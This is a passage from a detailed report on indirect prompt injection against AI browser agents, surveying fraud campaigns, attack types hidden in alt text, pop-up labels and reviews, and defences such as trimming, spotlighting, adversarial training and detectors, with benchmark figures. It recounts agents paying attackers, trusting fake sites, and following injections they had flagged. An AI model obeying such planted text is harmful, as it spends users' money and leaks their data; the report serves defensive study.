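Khodayari and colleagues tested injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised webpages supplied in four formats. Smaller models given the page as plain text followed the injected text most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the format preserved some of the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Structure may help a model to tell page content from instructions, but the injections were mostly crude texts with fixed wording. The trials also only involved summaries, so they don't show how often an agent with access to a user's accounts would act on injected text.

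### Attempts at fraud

Security companies have found fewer but more malicious examples. *Fooling AI Agents*, the March 2026 article with the note to AI readers, describes a scam advertisement found by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. The advertisement, for "military" glasses, contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported attempt of its kind and knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed advertising checker.

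Other pages Unit 42 found contained instructions to make unauthorised payments, delete data or disclose sensitive information. One promoted a phishing site that imitated a well-known betting platform. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now using indirect prompt injection, but it has little information about which attacks succeeded, so it rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted. The article also lists the company's products that protect against such attacks.

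Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by Zscaler, also a security company. In both, the attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their sites. One site imitated a software library's documentation and told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to rank it as the authentic site.

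Zscaler then sent its own agent to both sites with 26 different models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the imitation of DeBank to be legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model made this mistake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. This fits the argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that an agent needs some way to check a claim independently of the text.

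### The missing victims

None of these findings documents a user who lost money or data because a browser agent followed instructions on a page. One explanation is that attackers have had few targets. Gulf News describes the adoption of AI browsers as modest so far, partly because the agents are slow, and a criminal can reach far more people with an ordinary phishing email.

Victims may also be hard to find. In Zenity's attack on Comet, the agent still gave the user the expected reply. If an agent were tricked into changing the delivery address on an order, the customer would probably blame the courier when the order never arrived. The shop would have no obvious reason to suspect an attack, because the change would have come from the customer's own logged-in browser.

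## Reading less of the page

The simplest protection against the reviewer in the headphone shop is to keep the review out of the prompt, since an agent cannot follow text it never receives. But the agent may then lack something it needs. How serious this risk is depends on whether the text is relevant and whether it is trusted, which are easy to confuse. Text is relevant if the agent needs it for the user's task, and trusted if its author is allowed to direct the agent.

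For a user who has already chosen the headphones, the relevant text and the trusted text are largely the same, because the agent needs only what the shop's operator wrote. If the user asks for the best-reviewed headphones instead, the agent also needs the reviews, which strangers wrote.

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to finding the best-reviewed headphones | Product names, prices, Buy button | Customer reviews |
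| Not relevant | Newsletter form | Advertisement for a garden chair |

A harness can drop the advertisement without any loss to this user, but it can't do the task without the reviews. Developers have tried cutting text the user can't see, cutting text the task doesn't need, and replacing the page's text with a screenshot, but none of these methods depends on who wrote the text.

### Text the user cannot see

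Hidden text is an obvious thing to remove. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from live websites were in parts of the page that the browser doesn't display. Removing hidden text might also have stopped Zenity's attack on Anthropic's extension, which used hidden text in an email. The agent would then read roughly what the user could read, so a suspicious user could at least check the page for injections.

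*WebCanvas* (2024), a test of agents on live websites, uses visibility as one criterion when it selects interactive elements from the accessibility tree. BrowserGym offers a similar filter as an option, but Kerboua and colleagues, who built FocusAgent on BrowserGym, left it off in all their experiments. Their snapshots label the visible elements but also keep elements that aren't visible.

There are good reasons to keep ARIA labels and the hidden entries of closed menus. A shop's basket button may be a small picture whose only name is its ARIA label, and without the label the model receives an unnamed button. If the harness removes the hidden menu entries, the agent has to open one menu after another to find the right entry.

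FocusAgent's failures on WorkArena's office tasks suggest how much can depend on such text, although FocusAgent selects lines by relevance, not visibility. WorkArena's charts store their values in alt text or ARIA labels. With the full accessibility tree, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the values and answered four chart questions in one step each. When FocusAgent removed those lines, the same model used all 15 permitted steps on each question without finding the answer. In another task, FocusAgent kept the listing for a tablet but removed the button that expands its colour and storage options. The agent scrolled up and down looking for the options until it ran out of steps.

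Vardanyan notes that many sites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines because their developers did not put in the extra work. A filter that deletes invisible labels would therefore do the most harm on sites whose developers did that work. The harness could exempt labels and alt text, but an attacker can put text there too, as one of the attacks on FocusAgent described below did.

Filtering out hidden text does not remove the review on the headphone page, because the review is visible. The reviewer has little reason to hide the sentence addressed to AI assistants, since a user who sends an agent to the shop is probably not reading the page.

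### Trimming by relevance

FocusAgent removes text that the task doesn't seem to need, whether or not it is visible. A second, cheaper language model, the retriever, processes every snapshot before the main model receives it.

1. The harness numbers the lines of the accessibility tree.
2. The retriever receives the numbered tree and the user's task. It reasons about which lines might be useful and returns their numbers as ranges, such as 38 to 40.
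3. Ordinary code deletes the other lines, adds notes saying how many are missing, and passes the rest to the main model.

For a user who has chosen the headphones, the retriever might return the lines with the heading, price, saved card and Buy button. If the user asks whether the headphones are comfortable, it should return the line with the review.

Kerboua and colleagues tested FocusAgent on 330 WorkArena tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the main model. They compared it with two simpler approaches: cutting off the end of the page and searching for passages that share keywords with the task.

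| What the main model received | Tasks completed | Share of the tree removed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 53.6% | 0% | $55.60 |
| First 5,000 tokens or so | 44.5% | 44% | $28.30 |
| Keyword search, ten 200-token passages | 45.8% | 56% | $23.30 |
| Keyword search, ten 400-token passages | 53.3% | 32% | $34.30 |
| FocusAgent, GPT-5 mini as retriever | 53.2% | 61% | $38.10 |

The keyword search worked well only when it removed much less of the tree. Kerboua and colleagues think this is because it discards lines that share no words with the task but that the agent needs to understand the page. FocusAgent removed 61% of the tree with almost no change in the completion rate. However, each rate had a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the test could have missed a loss of several points.

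The choice of retriever also matters. GPT-4.1 completed 36.5% of WebArena tasks with the full tree, 39.6% with GPT-5 mini as the retriever, and 32.3% with the older GPT-4.1 mini as the retriever.

Trimming saves money only if the retriever removes enough text to pay for its own reading. If the main model costs $C_L$ per token, the retriever costs $C_S$, and a share α of the page remains, the condition is

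$$C_S + \alpha C_L \le C_L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha \le 1 - \frac{C_S}{C_L}$$

At the study's prices of $2 per million tokens for the main model and $0.40 for the retriever, the retriever had to remove at least 20% of the page to break even. It also slowed the agent down. With GPT-4.1 mini as the retriever, the two models together took an average of 10.1 seconds per step, compared with 2.5 seconds for the main model alone.

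The ordinary retriever is instructed to keep doubtful lines. When Kerboua and colleagues told it to remove them instead, it removed 71% of the tree on WorkArena, up from 51%, and task completion fell slightly, from 51.5% to 49.7%. Keeping doubtful lines makes sense for completing tasks, but it is the wrong default for security because they may include a stranger's text.

### FocusAgent under attack

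For their security tests, Kerboua and colleagues used a separate variant of FocusAgent. Its retriever has different instructions, which warn that someone may be trying to trick it and tell it to remove malicious content. They ran it on 114 tasks from WebArena's forum with three kinds of attack:

- A banner contained text in an image's alt text that sent the agent to another address.
- A pop-up covered the page and had similar text in the label of its close button, where the user could not see it.
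- A second kind of banner gave the agent a different task that closely resembled the user's own.

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is the task completion rate.

| Attack | Full tree | Full tree, main model warned | Retriever with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 51.8% | – / 50.9% | – / 51.8% |
| Banner | 32.4% / 34.8% | 32.1% / 39.2% | 0.9% / 42.1% |
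| Pop-up | 90.4% / 0% | 73.4% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Similar task | 66.4% / 5.3% | 44.7% / 33.6% | 0.9% / 47.4% |

The retriever almost eliminated all three attacks. Against the two banners, the agent also completed most of the tasks it could do without an attack.

In the pop-up test, the attack failed, but so did nearly every task. The injected text was in the close button's label, so the retriever removed the button, and the main model couldn't close the pop-up to reach the page underneath. Kerboua and colleagues suggest cleaning the label and keeping the button, but did not test this. When they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a warning instead of using the retriever, no pop-up attack succeeded, and the agent completed 20.2% of its tasks, compared with 1.8% with the retriever.

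It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from judging relevance, because the security variant both trims the page and looks for attacks, and the published results don't include the ordinary retriever under attack. Also, none of the three attacks put its text inside a forum post that the agent had to read for its task. In the headphone shop example, this is like testing an attack in the garden chair advertisement but not one in the reviews.

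### Can the retriever be misled?

The retriever is a language model that reads the whole page, including any injected text, so it can be manipulated in the same way as the main model. The harness accepts only line numbers from it, so a misled retriever can't click anything or send data anywhere. It could still pass on a line that an attacker wants the main model to see, or withhold one that the user needs, such as the price of a competing pair of headphones.

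The attack with a similar task came closest to testing this, because text about a similar task should look relevant, but only about one attempt in a hundred succeeded. Kerboua and colleagues found that the banner attacks rarely succeeded, and that when they did, it was typically on almost empty pages, such as an error page, where the injected text made up most of the content.

These results are encouraging against attacks with fixed wording. But Kerboua and colleagues report no test of an adaptive attack, in which someone who knows about the retriever revises the text until it gets through. The MUZZLE tests described earlier showed how much better revised injections can work than a fixed one.

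If the user asked about comfort, even a retriever that had not been misled would have to send part of the attack to the main model. In the shop's accessibility tree, the remark about long flights is on the same line as the sentence addressed to AI assistants. FocusAgent keeps or removes whole lines, so the main model would get both or neither. Smaller units would help only if the retriever could tell which sentence is an attack, which would make it an injection filter. D2Snap does delete individual sentences, but not because they look like attacks.

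### Screenshots instead of the DOM

A screenshot contains no HTML comments, metadata, alt text or ARIA labels, so it removes hidden markup more thoroughly than most filters. It still includes whatever the page displays, such as reviews and pop-ups.

Using screenshots removes some routes for an attacker and opens others. *WAInjectBench* lists which kinds of snapshot six published attacks contaminate. All six reach the screenshot, four reach the accessibility tree, and four reach the raw HTML. Posts by ordinary users reach all three. The two attacks that miss the accessibility tree work through images, one by altering a product photo and the other by altering the page's pixels. The second requires access to the model's parameters, which few attackers have for a commercial model. The list leaves out simple injections in HTML comments and metadata, which are common on live websites and would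 not appear in a screenshot.

Recent tests provide little evidence that screenshots make agents safer. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put pop-ups on copies of pages from ten real websites. The pop-ups resembled ordinary requests to sign in, confirm that the visitor is human or grant a permission. Their buttons led to a fake login page, a permission page or a file download.

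The researchers tested two agents running on the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One received only screenshots, and the other also received a numbered list of interactive elements from the DOM. Without any defence, the screenshot agent completed the attacker's goal in 92.0% of 540 runs, and the agent with both sources did so in 89.3%. Leaving out the DOM therefore gave no protection against a visible pop-up. For both agents, the injected text was visible only in the screenshot, so the test doesn't measure the danger of also reading injected text from the DOM.

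Two smaller comparisons added a screenshot to the accessibility tree. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 with both, a difference well within chance. The agent completed only about a tenth of its ordinary tasks, so both figures may be low because it was not capable enough to carry out the attacks. In WASP, GPT-4o began following the attacker's instructions somewhat more often when it had an annotated screenshot as well as the tree, but this could also be due to chance. Neither comparison included an agent with only a screenshot.

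Screenshots can also leave out evidence that would expose an attack. The pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues built looked harmless, and only the address in the HTML showed where a button led. The numbered list of elements omitted this address too, since it gave only each element's role and label. A harness with access to the DOM can give the agent the address, as *Region4Web* does for links that have no name, or check it with ordinary code.

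Snapshot formats are also hard to compare because converting a webpage can remove or alter text injected into it, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BrowseSafe++*. They converted webpages with injections into HTML, Markdown, accessibility trees and screenshots, and kept only pages where the injection was present in all four versions, moving it elsewhere on the page if necessary. Their collection therefore can't be used to measure how often a format protects an agent by losing the injection.

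Models can be worse at recognising an injection in a screenshot than the same injection in text. Researchers compared formats using the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.4 on its best text format but only 37.5 on screenshots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell much less, from 83.2 to 78.7. Replacing the DOM with screenshots may therefore make it harder for a filter to find the attacks that remain.

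### The case for reading more

Enomoto and colleagues provide the best evidence against reading less. Their strongest models completed many more WorkArena tasks with HTML than with the much shorter accessibility tree. The benefit was larger when the models reasoned more before each action. HTML raised GPT-5.1's completion rate by 17.5 percentage points at the higher reasoning setting and 8.8 points at the lower one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gains were 11.2 and 6.0 points.

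Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree helped less. GPT-5.1 gained 3.9 points with more reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.2. But the screenshot added only about 700 tokens per step, far fewer than HTML.

Kerboua and colleagues discuss these findings and argue that trimming is still worthwhile when cost or security matters, or when the main model is weak. Their results support the last point. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B completed 27.0% of WorkArena tasks with the full tree and 38.2% with GPT-5 mini as the retriever. But the stronger models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are older than the models that gained most from HTML. A developer who starts with an accessibility tree and trims it further may be leaving out information that newer models could use.

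How far this conflicts with security depends on which part of the HTML helps. Enomoto and colleagues suspect it is the layout information, which is normally written by the shop's developer rather than by customers. If so, a harness could keep the layout information and still remove comments, hidden text and the reviews. Enomoto and colleagues did not test their suspicion by removing the layout information alone, and their experiments covered only one business platform and no attacks.

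The harness can also read parts of the page that it doesn't pass on to the main model. Class names and link addresses, for example, may help it work out where a review begins or where a button leads.

### Tasks that can do without strangers' text

Reading less works best when everything the task requires comes from people the user has reason to trust, as when the agent buys a particular pair of headphones, reorders an earlier purchase or changes the user's own address. For these tasks, the agent needs product names, prices, form fields and buttons, so the harness can leave out reviews and most advertisements. This is harder on a marketplace, where an outside seller may have written the product description.

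Some tasks depend on strangers' opinions but don't require the agent to read what they wrote. If the "best-reviewed" headphones are those with the highest average rating, the agent needs only the shop's star ratings. A number can't contain an instruction to change the delivery address. It can still be false, and attackers could influence ratings in the StakeBench tests described earlier. A false rating might leave the user with worse headphones, but it would give the agent no reason to open the account settings.

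To summarise reviews, answer an email or find out whether headphones are comfortable on long flights, an agent has to read what other people wrote. A retriever can leave out unrelated posts so that the model reads text from fewer strangers, but it can't exclude every stranger's text, and one hostile review is enough for an attack.

Many requests combine both kinds of work, such as finding comfortable headphones and then buying them. The harness can include the reviews while the agent compares headphones and omit them at checkout. This reduces the exposure during payment only if the reviewer's sentence doesn't remain in the agent's history or its notes from earlier pages.

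## Training models and filters to ignore injected instructions

If a user asks an agent how comfortable something is, the agent may have to read reviews, including one that contains injected instructions. Several defences leave that review in the prompt and try to make the model ignore those instructions. Developers can mark page text as data, train the model to give it lower priority than the user's request, or have a separate program check each page for injections. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they don't limit what a misled agent can do.

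### Marking untrusted text

The simplest measure is to tell the model which part of the prompt came from a webpage. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) found that Browser Use's basic prompt at the time had no boundary around the page's HTML and no warning about injections. The HTML also came at the end of the prompt, and earlier research cited in the paper suggests that models give extra weight to text at the beginning and end.

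Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft developed a more thorough method in 2024 and called it spotlighting. It comes in three forms:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking changes the text throughout, for example by replacing each space with a rare character. The review would then begin "Comfortable^on^long^flights".
- Encoding converts the text into another notation, such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

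The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. Datamarking repeats the reminder throughout a long page, whereas a delimiter may be thousands of tokens away. Encoding separates the text most clearly, but weaker models make mistakes when they decode it.

Microsoft now uses spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a separate detector, Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. David C also recommends marking outside content to make attacks harder, and notes that even wrapping it in XML tags can help. But the probes that Ye and colleagues used on gpt-oss-20b suggest that a model may give more weight to the style of a text than to the markers around it. Web agents also raise the problem of what to mark. If the harness marks the whole snapshot, the shop's delivery terms look as untrustworthy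 as the customer's review.

### Training a model to rank instructions

A model also has to learn what to do with marked text. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published a training method called the instruction hierarchy, which uses examples containing instructions from sources of different rank, such as the developer, the user and a webpage. The model learns to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones, and to answer as if any conflicting instructions were not there. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains a planted command, for instance, the correct answer would summarize everything else on the page.

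OpenAI's current "chain of command" is a version of the same ranking, and the company trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in webpages and tool results, as Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) note in *BrowseSafe*, a study by Perplexity and Purdue University. This kind of training has not been fully effective, since OpenAI's o1 had learned such a ranking and still began following the injected instructions in most of the WASP attacks.

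### StruQ and SecAlign

Two methods from the University of California, Berkeley, and its partners, both first released in 2024, train models to separate instructions from data. The first, StruQ, borrows an idea from parameterised queries. Ordinary code puts the user's request and the outside text into separate channels, marking the start of each with reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of those tokens from the outside text so that an attacker cannot imitate the boundary. The researchers then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on specialised examples, some of which had commands planted in the data channel. The correct answer always responded only to the user's request.

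A database enforces its separation, whereas a model trained with StruQ has only learned to respect it. SecAlign tries to strengthen this lesson by showing the model what not to do as well. For each prompt *x* that contains an injection, the training data has a good answer $y_w$, which responds to the user, and a bad answer $y_l$, which obeys the injection. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

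Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely than before and the bad one less likely. In 2025, some of the same researchers applied the method to a larger general-purpose model, Meta SecAlign, which other developers can download.

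Methods like these address only instruction injections, not data injections such as a fake Buy button.

### Training against an automated attacker

Developers of commercial browser agents now train their models on attacks in simulated or real browsing tasks. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic said it uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The company places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they look authoritative or urgent.

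OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a training loop in which a second language model plays the attacker:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries it in the simulator again, several times if necessary, before it settles on a final version.
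4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacking model for successful attacks, so it improves over time.
5. OpenAI trains the browser agent to resist the attacks that worked, then repeats the process.

The attacking model can read reasoning that OpenAI does not show to outsiders, which should help the company find weaknesses before criminals do. Some of the attacks it found took tens or hundreds of steps. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

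OpenAI used these attacks to train a new version of the Atlas agent and gave it to all users in December 2025. The post doesn't include attack success rates from before or after the training, so we can't tell how much it helped. Zenity reported its own attacks on Atlas to OpenAI the following month.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that examines page content for injections, usually before the agent's model acts on it. If it raises an alarm, the harness can withhold the page, warn the model or stop the task. *WAInjectBench* describes several ways to build one from a language model:

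- Ask a capable model directly whether the text contains a malicious instruction. PromptArmor does this with GPT-4o.
- Give a model a secret word to repeat, followed by the text to check. If the word is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text. This is called known-answer detection.
- Convert the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a simple classifier on such lists.
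- Fine-tune a model on examples of harmful and harmless text, as Meta did for Prompt Guard. DataSentinel combines fine-tuning with known-answer detection and trains against a simulated attacker.

A detector can miss an attack or flag harmless content. False alarms matter a good deal on the web, where harmless pages are full of instructions such as "enter your postcode". David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

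#### WAInjectBench

*WAInjectBench* tested 12 detectors, including combinations, on material from six published attacks on web agents. The dataset contains 991 malicious pieces of text, such as comments and emails, and 2,707 harmless ones of the same kinds. It also contains 2,022 malicious images and 948 harmless ones, most of them screenshots. The table shows the share of attacks found by the best single detector for text and the best for images, both of which used GPT-4o.

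| Malicious content | PromptArmor, text | GPT-4o, screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and issues from WASP | 61% | 93% |
| Added page elements with an explicit instruction | 92% | 78% |
| Pop-ups | 1% | 75% |
| Altered product photos | 40% of captions with an explicit instruction | 0% |
| Invisible changes to the page's pixels | not tested | 0% |

False alarms were rare, at about 0.1% of harmless texts and 0.3% of harmless screenshots. But PromptArmor found only 28% of all the malicious text, and none of the malicious text that lacked an explicit instruction. The image detector had an advantage with pop-ups because they visibly change the page.

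The researchers also combined the text detectors so that an alarm from any of them counted. This raised the detection rate to only 31% and increased the false-alarm rate to 1.7%. For images, the combination found 50% of attacks but flagged 14% of harmless images.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be troublesome, because a page contains many pieces of text. The combined text detector flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issues, and the pages they came from had an average of 6.717 each. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one on such a page is

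$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 15.5\%$$

On a product page with 30 harmless reviews, it would be about 53%. An agent that abandoned every flagged page would often fail to answer the question about comfort.

A classifier trained on WASP's injections detected 90% of other WASP injections but none from any other attack. The detectors also did worse against an attacker who knew about them. When the researchers rewrote WASP's injections to be harder to detect, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The main results give 61% for the original injections, and the paper does not explain the difference. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

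#### BrowseSafe

*BrowseSafe*, the forerunner of BrowseSafe++, tests detectors on whole HTML pages. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues based the pages on 100,000 anonymised samples of content that a browser agent had read in everyday use. Their dataset has 14,719 pages, some with injections and some without, of which 3,680 are reserved for testing. They added distracting elements such as harmless comments, hidden form fields and invisible labels to both kinds of page, so that a detector could not score well by treating any hidden text as an attack.

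Average detection accuracy across more than 20 models fell from about 90% on pages without distracting elements to 81% on pages with three. The models also detected hidden attacks better than visible ones, averaging 91% for injections in HTML comments but 74% for injections worked into a visible paragraph, which is where the reviewer's sentence appears.

The researchers fine-tuned a medium-sized open model from Alibaba on the training pages to make BrowseSafe, which the table compares with other models. The false-alarm figures are calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks found and the share of clean pages passed.

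| Detector | Attacks found | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 22% | under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | 66% | under 1% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 80% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 87% | 27% |
| BrowseSafe | 84% | 2% |

BrowseSafe had the best balance and took less than a second per page, while Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds. But BrowseSafe was trained on pages built the same way as the test pages, and Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues say that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. When they left certain placements out of the training data, such as a particular kind of hidden element, its F1 score on those placements was 79, compared with 90 in the standard test. It missed about one attack in six in the standard test.

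In the full design, the harness splits a long page into chunks. If the detector flags any chunk, the harness replaces the whole page with a short note that explains the problem without repeating the suspicious text, so the agent can try another approach and tell the user. If the detector wrongly flags a checkout page, the agent can't complete the purchase.

#### The newest results

BrowseSafe++, the October 2026 successor, consists mainly of injections that Perplexity found on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues paired each page with a copy missing only the injection. They trained two small detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard, to score each attacked page higher than its clean copy. The table gives results for accessibility trees. The detection rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

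| Detector | Attacks found | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, text | 92% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 4.8% |

Recent general-purpose models can find nearly all of these attacks, but those that do also flag many clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard did better on raw HTML, finding about 98% of attacks and flagging 1.35% of clean pages. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading commercial models.

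Chen and colleagues' collection probably makes detection look easier than it is. They started with pages flagged by an existing classifier or a list of typical phrases, then kept a page only if three commercial models largely agreed that it contained an injection. Attacks that such models tend to miss were therefore unlikely to be included.

Half of the test pages contain an attack, but Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on only about one page in 124,000 on the open web. At that rate, a detector that flags 1.35% of clean pages would raise around 1,700 false alarms for every page with an injection. An agent that reads a lot of email or visits riskier sites would have fewer false alarms per injection, but most alarms would still be false unless attacks were far more common.

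#### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave each model the same page twice, once asking whether it contained an injection and once with an ordinary user task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged the same page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%.

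This is a reason to run a detector separately even if it uses the same model as the agent. It also means a developer cannot use a model's detection score to infer how well an agent built on that model resists injected instructions.

### Anthropic's figures for browser use

Anthropic publishes more figures than most developers do on how well its agents resist injections, but it chose the tests behind those figures.

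In November 2025, three months after the pilot of its Chrome extension, Anthropic reported a test with an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The reported success rates are shares of all the attacks a model encountered, so they don't show how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
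|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the new safeguards, which included better classifiers and better steering of the model after an alarm. The older Sonnet 4 with these safeguards was much harder to attack than Opus 4.5 without them. Anthropic described even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

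Its help pages now list a rate of less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 in the extension's current configuration, again from an internal test that combines known techniques. The pages don't include the number of attempts, so this figure is hard to compare with the 1.4%.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. According to The Decoder, its system card (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model) lists no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. The result is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and real attackers don't choose their methods at random. Anthropic has released newer models since.

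The rates are much higher in some other tests. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a system through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

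System cards also include results from an injection test that is not limited to browsers, designed by the outside security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with competitors comes from Anthropic's own document.

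### Adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks have defeated most published defences of this kind, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Chen and colleagues cite that paper as a reason to test agents against adaptive attacks. They ran seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with the injection from the original page and then, if it failed, with up to 63 revised versions. The table shows four of the seven models.

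| Agent's model | Original injection | After revisions | After revisions, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

Before any revisions, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked equally safe. The last column covers attacks meant to change something in the test environment, such as a file or a message. Changing the delivery address would be an attack of this kind. The other attacks only aimed to alter the agent's answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted the more harmful kind much better, so training may have its largest effect on the attacks that matter most.

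These rates are much higher than those in Gray Swan's test, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of attempts. The revising program also had detailed feedback on each failure, which an outsider attacking a commercial product might not get.

### What a small success rate means

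OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. David C gave a similar warning for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that month. He argues that marking, training and detection all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He says developers should distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and should not use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

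A small success rate can add up to a large risk. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of hostile pages, and an agent reads 100 of them. If each page is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

At Anthropic's 0.08% attack success rate, the chance that at least one of 100 hostile pages succeeds would be about 8%. An agent would have to do a lot of ordinary browsing to meet 100 hostile pages, but an attacker who can email the user could supply that many in a day.

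Real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how much measured rates can differ from rates that assume independence. The middle column is calculated from the measured rate for one attempt, assuming independence.

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
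| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Some attacks failed no matter how often the attacker tried them, and others presumably succeeded quickly. Assuming that attempts were independent therefore overstated the chance of at least one success in this test.

It also doesn't show how successes cluster. Khodayari and colleagues found that many people who write injections copy the same text. If all 100 hostile pages have identical text that either always works on this agent or never does, and 1% of such texts work, there is a 1% chance that all 100 pages succeed and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of successes is still one, the same as if each page independently had a 1% chance of success.

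Clustering benefits an attacker who can test a text in advance, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation. In the headphone shop, a reviewer who found a sentence that worked reliably could post it once and reach every customer whose agent read the reviews.

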